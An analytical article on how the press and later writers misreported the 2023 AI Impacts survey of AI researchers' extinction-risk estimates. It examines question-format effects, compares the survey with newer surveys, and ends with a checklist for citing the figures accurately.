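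Most of these errors made researchers look less worried than their answers showed. The missing "at least", The Independent's 48%, Felton's means and both of Gizmodo's mistakes all had this effect. VentureBeat's "at least a 10% chance" is the clearest exception. Many outlets did exaggerate by reducing "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction alone, but these reports show little sign that journalists changed the numbers to make them more frightening.

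### Mistakes about the survey itself

The Washington Examiner reported the 5% extinction figure accurately but confused two sets of forecasts about AI's abilities. It wrote that AI had a 50% chance of outperforming humans on "all 39 tasks" by 2047. The 2047 forecast was for HLMI, and the 39 tasks were a separate list, each with its own forecast.

The Washington Examiner also wrongly listed installing the wiring in a new home among the tasks that AI would probably manage within a decade. Respondents expected AI to manage most of the 39 tasks within ten years, but they expected it to be 17 years before AI could do the wiring.

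Several outlets misdescribed the people who took the survey. Gizmodo called them "the leading AI scientists", although a single paper at one of the six venues was enough for an invitation. The Decoder called them "attendees" at six conferences, but AI Impacts had invited authors, and one of the venues is a journal. An accurate description would be "researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues".

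Gizmodo also wrote that the researchers conducted the study in December. AI Impacts says people answered in October. The two-month error could matter to someone comparing the answers with that autumn's news, though it matters little for a long-run forecast.

### Grace's comment to New Scientist

Grace told New Scientist that most researchers don't find it strongly implausible that AI will destroy humanity, and that this "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". The Washington Examiner reprinted her comment in full.

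The results support her on this point. The exact percentage depends heavily on the question and the statistic, but a news report that most researchers see more than a tiny risk would have been accurate for any of the questions.

However, 42% of respondents to the overall-impact question gave extremely bad outcomes a chance below 5%, and up to 36% may have given them no chance at all. "Non-minuscule" is vague, and respondents who chose 5% may have meant little more than that they couldn't rule the outcome out. Grace's comment describes most respondents' answers well, but it doesn't show how carefully they had thought about them.

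Few readers would have seen the whole comment. Business Insider quoted the phrase about a "non-minuscule risk" but not the comparison with the exact percentage, and DailyAI quoted only the preceding sentence of the comment. New Scientist put the exact percentage in its headline, as AI Impacts had done in its press release.

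## How much the wording of the questions affects the numbers

A researcher who answers 5% may have a considered view that the chance is one in 20, or may only mean that extinction is unlikely but possible. The results look the same either way. Asking the question in a different form can help to separate the two, because a researcher with a considered view should give a similar answer to both forms.

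### Asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage

The largest known shift comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. In 2023 Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues reported a survey of 912 college graduates that used some of the tournament's questions. The graduates first answered in percentages, and their medians were close to those of the superforecasters and experts.

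The researchers then went back to people from the same sample with a different version of the questions. Respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
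|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a population of eight billion, that lowers the expected number of deaths from 160 million to about 270.

Either version could have distorted the answers. Most everyday percentages lie between 1 and 99, so people asked for a percentage may give a number in that range even if they think the event is almost impossible. A list that includes one-in-ten-million events may lower answers just as strongly. Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the answer format together, so their result can't show how much each contributed.

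The "1 in X" format may itself have lowered the answers a little. A risk tends to seem larger when written this way, so someone who wants to express "very unlikely" might choose a larger X to compensate. But that effect is modest, and it is hard to see how it could produce a factor of 600,000.

The examples probably mattered more. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger described a follow-up that left the rarest events off the list of examples. Several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they would have gone lower with a longer list, then 1 in 30 million, like 2%, is not a settled belief.

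Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then moved to one in 70,000 after he gave her the figure for lightning. The actual figure was about one in 50,000. Karger said he didn't know whether examples improve forecasts on average. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment at the time, and early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. Researchers can check the accuracy of forecasts about stings and lightning, but not about extinction.

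At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the "1-in-X" version on superforecasters or subject experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion during the tournament did not materially move either group towards the other. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI did fall from 6% to 3%, but that is tiny next to the graduates' shift. This resistance to counterarguments suggests that the experts had real opinions, but it doesn't show that they would have given similar numbers in another format.

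### Could 5% mean a much smaller chance?

Grace and colleagues raised the graduates' results in the limitations section of their January 2024 paper. They wrote that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers "at some scale", though expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. Grace replied at greater length in her October 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts, saying that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once.

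Grace argues that if the box seemed to call for a whole number, a respondent whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this does not change the median.

Her argument works for people who have a number in mind. Many respondents may have had only a feeling that extinction was very unlikely, and 5% is a natural way to write that down. Karger cited Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Someone who answered 5% could therefore have been close to dismissing the risk.

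Grace also points out that many people gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and asks what those would mean if 5% really meant less than 1%. It would be strange if a group's true beliefs included many probabilities above 10% but hardly any around 5%.

Suppose everyone who answered below 10% on the general extinction question meant practically zero. They make up 53% of the group, so the median would drop to practically zero. But 47% would still have given at least 10%, and the mean would still be at least 13%, because the answers below 10% can contribute only about three points to it. The median, reported in headlines as "5%", is therefore much more sensitive to this problem than the mean, reported as "one in six". The mean would fall sharply only if a different format also shrank the answers of 20% and 50%, and we can't tell from the graduates' medians whether it would.

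Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave similar or higher answers, which Grace considers further evidence against the lower figure. She argues that if examples of rare events lastingly lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about AI risk would have come across such examples and given lower answers. This is weak evidence, because people who already found the risk alarming had more reason to think about it.

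The people who had thought least about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which is a problem for her case. AI Impacts rightly uses this result to show that enthusiasts did not create the headline figure. But these respondents chose either "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", or "a little", for those who had discussed the subject a few times. Few of them can have had a settled estimate before they reached the question, so their giving the same number as everyone else suggests that 5% is partly a stock answer.

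Grace is more convincing when she says that, even if the effect proved widespread, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. The median graduate in the "1-in-X" version rated extinction from AI by 2100 as a hundred times less likely than a person's death by lightning, and an estimate that low needs as much justification as one of 5%.

### The 69-year gap between two questions about automation

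The 2023 survey includes evidence that AI researchers' answers depend on how a question is worded. AI Impacts asked in two ways when machines would be able to outperform people at everything. The question about HLMI covered every task and received 1,714 answers. The question about "full automation of labor" covered every occupation, meaning that machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than human workers, and received 774 answers.

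| Combined forecast | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for HLMI and for the automation of every occupation are 69 years apart. They should be close together, because both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Counting from 2023, respondents put the automation of every occupation about four times as far away as HLMI at the 50% level, and three and a half times as far at the 10% level. The 50% dates were also more than 60 years apart in 2016 and 2022, so the gap is not peculiar to one sample.

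Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ, and the two questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made them more aware of the obstacles. Based on interviews held while testing the questions, the team also suspect that some people thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about HLMI, or took "automatable" to mean that employers had actually automated the job.

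A cleaner comparison in the same survey changed only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents received a set of probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received a set of years and estimated the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who estimated years and 34 for those who estimated probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight in the forecast of 2047. AI researchers were evidently subject to a format effect despite their technical training, although the effect was a factor of two, far smaller than 600,000.

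By comparison, the medians for extinction and extremely bad outcomes look steady, with three at 5% and one at 10%. AI Impacts describes the finding of at least a 5% chance as "robust across question variants". That is fair for the variations it tried, but they were small. The general extinction question and the 100-year question differ by five words, while the two automation questions have different definitions, instructions and lead-ups. The means also vary more than the medians, from 9% to 19.4%.

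All four questions asked for percentages. If a percentage box draws people towards 5%, it would do so on every question, and the medians would agree for that reason. AI Impacts could test this by randomly assigning researchers to answer in percentages or in the "1-in-X" format, with or without examples of rare events in each case. This would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples among the researchers whose answers the headlines report.

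### What researchers mention without a prompt

All four questions also mentioned extinction. A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) took the opposite approach with an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv to take the survey. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) presented the first findings, based on 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers to the open question.

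Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% (roughly 126 people) mentioned existential risk, which ranked 16th among the concerns. Malicious use was first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer up to three. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate from existential risk (3.4%), although the 2023 survey's extinction questions covered disempowerment and one of them was about control. The three categories total 8.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Not everyone who worries about control has a catastrophe in mind, so the comparable share is probably between 3.4% and 8.4%.

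Karanam, who did most of the sorting, makes a similar point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledging that subjective judgment shaped the categories and writing that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Even so, the rest of the article's title is "Our survey suggests not". The open question can't support that answer, because respondents may have had several concerns but were asked for only one.

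The share of people who name a risk as their greatest worry can be zero when the median probability they give it is not, and vice versa. Suppose 100 researchers all see a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that AI will flood elections with false information. If they all name false information as their greatest worry, the share naming extinction is 0%, but the median probability of extinction is 5%. If instead three of the 100 name extinction and the other 97 consider it impossible, the share is 3% and the median is 0%.

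The 2023 results show that researchers can hold these views at the same time. When AI Impacts asked about 11 worrying scenarios, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median respondent still gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues' main result is therefore consistent with the 5%. It shows that extinction is seldom the first thing on researchers' minds, which asking how likely it is can't reveal.

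O'Donovan and colleagues go further and argue that the 2023 survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that it treated researchers as experts who could predict the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about the diversity or uncertainty of researchers' views. The objection about prediction is reasonable, and Grace and colleagues give a similar warning. The objection about diversity is less convincing, since the answers on extinction ranged widely and disagreement was among the survey's main findings.

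The UCL survey is less likely than the AI Impacts survey to represent its field. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people invited, which is the figure AI Impacts compares with its own 15%. About 5% of those invited finished the UCL survey, and about 14% finished the AI Impacts one. The UCL team offered no payment and, as AI Impacts points out, doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure bias in who took part. It also invited people who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects, so differences between the surveys may reflect the respondents as well as the questions.

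### Objections to what the questions assume

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to assuming that HLMI will exist. Of the four questions, only the one about overall impact makes that assumption, and it had the lowest mean, so there is no sign that the assumption inflated the numbers.

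Not all researchers accept the premise that HLMI will exist one day. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. But "inevitable" is a stronger word than the 2023 survey used, and a researcher could reject it and still expect HLMI.

Dietterich's broader criticism, which is harder to answer, is that he doubts most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Nobody asked them to justify their predictions, and they took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, so they could hardly have done such an analysis while answering. This is a strong reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but a weaker objection to using the survey to learn what researchers think, since people can hold opinions they have never analysed.

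Tim van Erven dismissed the questions, which left the mechanism unclear, as "baseless speculation". Naming a mechanism would not necessarily produce lower or more careful answers. The loss-of-control question comes closest to naming one, and respondents gave it the highest answers of the four. A more detailed scenario would be easier to analyse, but it would leave out every other route to the same outcome.

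Van Erven also said that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question, though not necessarily "to the exclusion of all else". The 2023 survey also included questions about inequality, biased systems and other present-day harms. Grace defends asking about extinction well, but she gives no reason to ask for a percentage rather than "1 in X".

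## Citing the figures now

As of December 2026, the survey answers are more than three years old, but writers still quote them. A writer who wants a figure first has to decide whether a newer survey would answer the question better. If not, the writer has to choose between citing the preprint and citing the journal article published in October 2025.

### The preprint and the journal article

It is usually better to cite the article than the preprint. The results are the same, but Grace and colleagues rewrote some of the sentences that had led reporters into mistakes. For example, they changed "nontrivial possibility" to "at least 5% likely". The new wording makes it harder for a hurried reporter to leave out the "at least".

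Grace and colleagues also revised the abstract. They added "Depending on how we asked", rounded the share of optimists from 68.3% to 68%, and replaced "superhuman AI" with "high-level machine intelligence". The sentence about optimists no longer mentions extinction, only "extremely bad outcomes". The new abstract still gives no response rate and no median or mean for any catastrophic outcome. It now claims that "most groups responded at similar rates", although researchers in industry were much less likely to respond.

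Some figures are easier to find in the preprint:

| Figure | Journal article | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of 5% and 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4% for the extinction questions | Only as bars in a chart | Yes |
| Shares of 47%, 51% and 41% giving at least 10% | Yes | Only the range in the text |
| One in ten giving extremely bad outcomes at least 25% | No | Yes |

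Anyone who wants to report "one in six" therefore has to cite the preprint, or measure a bar.

The article repeats two of the preprint's mistakes: "greater than 10%" in the text, and the faulty table comparing people by how much they had thought about the subject. Writers should use "at least 10%" whichever version they cite.

Citing the article can also introduce two errors. It covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a figure copied without its year could come from either. It appeared in October 2025, so calling it "a 2025 study" makes the 2023 answers look two years more recent than they are.

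In an appendix to the article, the median on the extinction questions is 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. A small difference in opinion could produce that gap, but "AI researchers say 5%" would still be a poor description of the respondents who had studied in Asia.

### The survey that followed

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking for something more recent than the 2023 figures. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. In October, AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon". It has since published its next set of results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

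That report is the place to start for a claim about what AI researchers think now. The 2023 figures are still the right ones to use for claims about 2023, for checking older articles, and as a baseline for measuring change.

A comparison between the two surveys should use the same question and the same statistic, and should give little weight to small differences. If AI Impacts divided the 1,580 people among the questions as it did in 2023, about 750 of them answered the general extinction question. In that case, chance alone could plausibly move the mean by two percentage points between the surveys, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% by four or five.

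### How later writers have used the figures

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wrote that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents gave more than a 10% chance to "catastrophic outcomes from AI progress". He kept both percentages, so readers can tell that the 40% are people and the 10% is a probability. But "more than" should be "at least", and he doesn't identify the question, so the figure could be the 38% from the overall-impact question or the 41% from the 100-year question. "Catastrophic" is also weaker than the survey's wording, since a disaster that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not close to extinction.

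Field's other figures from AI Impacts seem to come from a different year. He reports that the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and that "10% answered 2026". The 2061 date matches the 2016 survey, while the 2023 forecast was 2047. But he describes a survey of thousands of authors, which fits only 2023. He also seems to have turned a 10% probability into a share of people, the mistake The Decoder and Computerworld made in January 2024. In the 2016 survey's combined forecast, the probability reached 10% in 2025.

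He also ran his own survey of 111 respondents, in which 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure can't be compared with the 38%, because people can agree that a risk deserves concern without assigning it a particular probability. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

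*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* opens with the 2022 survey, reporting that 48% of respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome from AI at 10% or more. It states the threshold correctly, uses the survey's own words for the outcome and gives the year. Most of the January 2024 reports did not do all three.

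The details around the number are less accurate. The page describes the sample as 738 conference "attendees", but AI Impacts invited authors, and only 559 people answered that question. The page also leaves out the assumption that HLMI will exist.

The choice of year is harder to defend. The 2023 survey had nearly five times as many answers to the same question, and 38% of them were at least 10%. The website's older figure makes this level of concern look ten percentage points more common than the later survey found. The website gained little from this, because it could have cited 47% or 51% from the 2023 questions that name extinction or comparable disempowerment directly.

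### Newer surveys and forecasts

Several numbers published in 2026 look like updates to the 5%. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, surveyed their expected attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters made in May and June. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* covers a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports on another survey of AI researchers.

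| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Period and condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, 100-year question | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or comparable disempowerment, caused by AI | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| February 2026 summit survey | 59 people in existential risk and AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
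| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts on its panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Axios | 272 international experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on a similar scale | 2025 to 2030, for each of 24 risks | 21.5% for the highest risk |
| Sandle | AI researchers | None (a question about policy) | None | More than half favour slowing or stopping frontier AI |

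The summit survey has the wording closest to AI Impacts' own, so it is the easiest to misuse. "AI safety leaders put the risk at 25%" is nearly right, though the question didn't mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. "AI experts now put the risk at 25%" would be badly wrong, because people who already consider these risks urgent are much more likely to build a career around them and to be invited to such a meeting. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, which was the median answer among AI researchers in 2023.

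The gap between the two groups depends on the statistic used. The summit's median is five times the median for the 100-year question, but its mean is only about 2.4 times the mean for that question. High estimates were common enough at the summit to raise the median as well as the mean.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% figure assumes rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, the median is 2%. The panel also estimated the chance of mass death, while the 2023 survey asked about extinction or disempowerment. The 10% therefore doesn't show that experts' fears have doubled since 2023.

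A fairer comparison is with the institute's own 2022 tournament, where the AI experts' median for nearly the same outcome by 2100 was 12%, with no assumption about the pace of progress. Even the rapid scenario shows no increase over that figure, so the apparent doubling disappears when the outcomes match. This isn't good evidence of a fall either, because the experts were different people and only a few dozen took part in 2022.

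The MIT result covers more than one kind of outcome. Axios opened its report with a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Under the study's definition, a financial loss of more than $100 billion would also count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same sum, or 50 deaths, to define a "major AI-driven harm event", and its median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050. The same loss can therefore count as a catastrophe in one study and as a much lesser category of harm in another.

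Axios also described the period as "the next five years", although the experts were asked about 2025 to 2030 and the article appeared in July 2026. "One in five" happens to be close to the 2023 survey's mean of 19.4% for loss of control, so a reader who half remembers one figure could easily take the other as confirmation.

Sandle's figure is a share of people who favour a policy. The nearest result from 2023 is the 34.7% who said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The gap between that and Sandle's figure of more than half may not reflect a change in opinion, because AI Impacts asked about the rate of global progress and did not offer "stop" as an answer. Before citing the newer figure, a writer should check the survey itself for the wording, the number of respondents and how the organisers found them.

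Figures from different surveys may not be comparable even when the wording matches. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by a different team that described the worst outcome in the same words, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Its 524 respondents, who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, gave a median of 2%. AI Impacts' surveys found a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The lower figure in 2019 is more likely due to some difference in the survey, perhaps the questions that came first or the people who chose to answer, than to researchers' worry falling by more than half and then recovering completely.

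### Why one researcher's estimate is not a trend

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that prominent figures had backed the warning. One was Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts and now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hubinger's figure does not show that the estimated risk has risen from 5% in 2023, because it is one researcher's estimate and the 5% came from a survey of many researchers.

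The 5% is the median answer of a large group, while Hubinger's estimate is one person's. He puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, so his figure for a century must also be above 10%. That would have placed him among the 41% of those asked the 100-year question in 2023 who gave 10% or more. His view could therefore be as common among researchers now as it was three years ago.

The periods also differ. If the risk is constant from year to year, 10% in a decade implies a yearly risk about 20 times as high as 5% in a century. AI Impacts has no earlier figure for the next decade to use as a starting point, because none of its four questions asked about that period.

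Hubinger's warning is still newsworthy, and a writer can report it as the view of someone who works at a leading AI company. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* did this with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda's figure, as quoted there, has no time limit, so a writer shouldn't combine it with Hubinger's as "researchers say 10%".

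Individual estimates can show a change in one person's opinion if that person answers the same question twice. If Anyone Builds It quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying in 2023 that his estimate was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The same page has two estimates from Christiano, also from 2023, that differ only in the outcome, and a list with one number per person could use either. He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future by then.

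### A checklist and two model sentences

Before publishing a figure from the 2023 survey, a writer should be able to fill in six things:

- Question: which of the four it was. Only the overall-impact question assumes that HLMI will exist.
- Statistic: a median, a mean or a share of people. A share needs its threshold, with "at least".
- Outcome: "extinction or similar" is about as short as an accurate description can be. For the overall-impact question, it is "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction".
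- Period: none for the general extinction and loss-of-control questions, 100 years for the third, and "the long run" for overall impact.
- Population: researchers who had published at leading AI venues, with the number who answered that particular question. A longer piece should add the 15% response rate.
- Date: October 2023, whatever the date of the publication cited.

A headline can't hold all six, but it can avoid contradicting any of them:

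> Half of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 5% risk of extinction or similar from AI

The body of the report has room for the rest. This version uses the general extinction question and gives all three statistics:

> In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely they thought future AI advances were to ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5%, the mean was 16%, and 47% put the chance at 10% or more.
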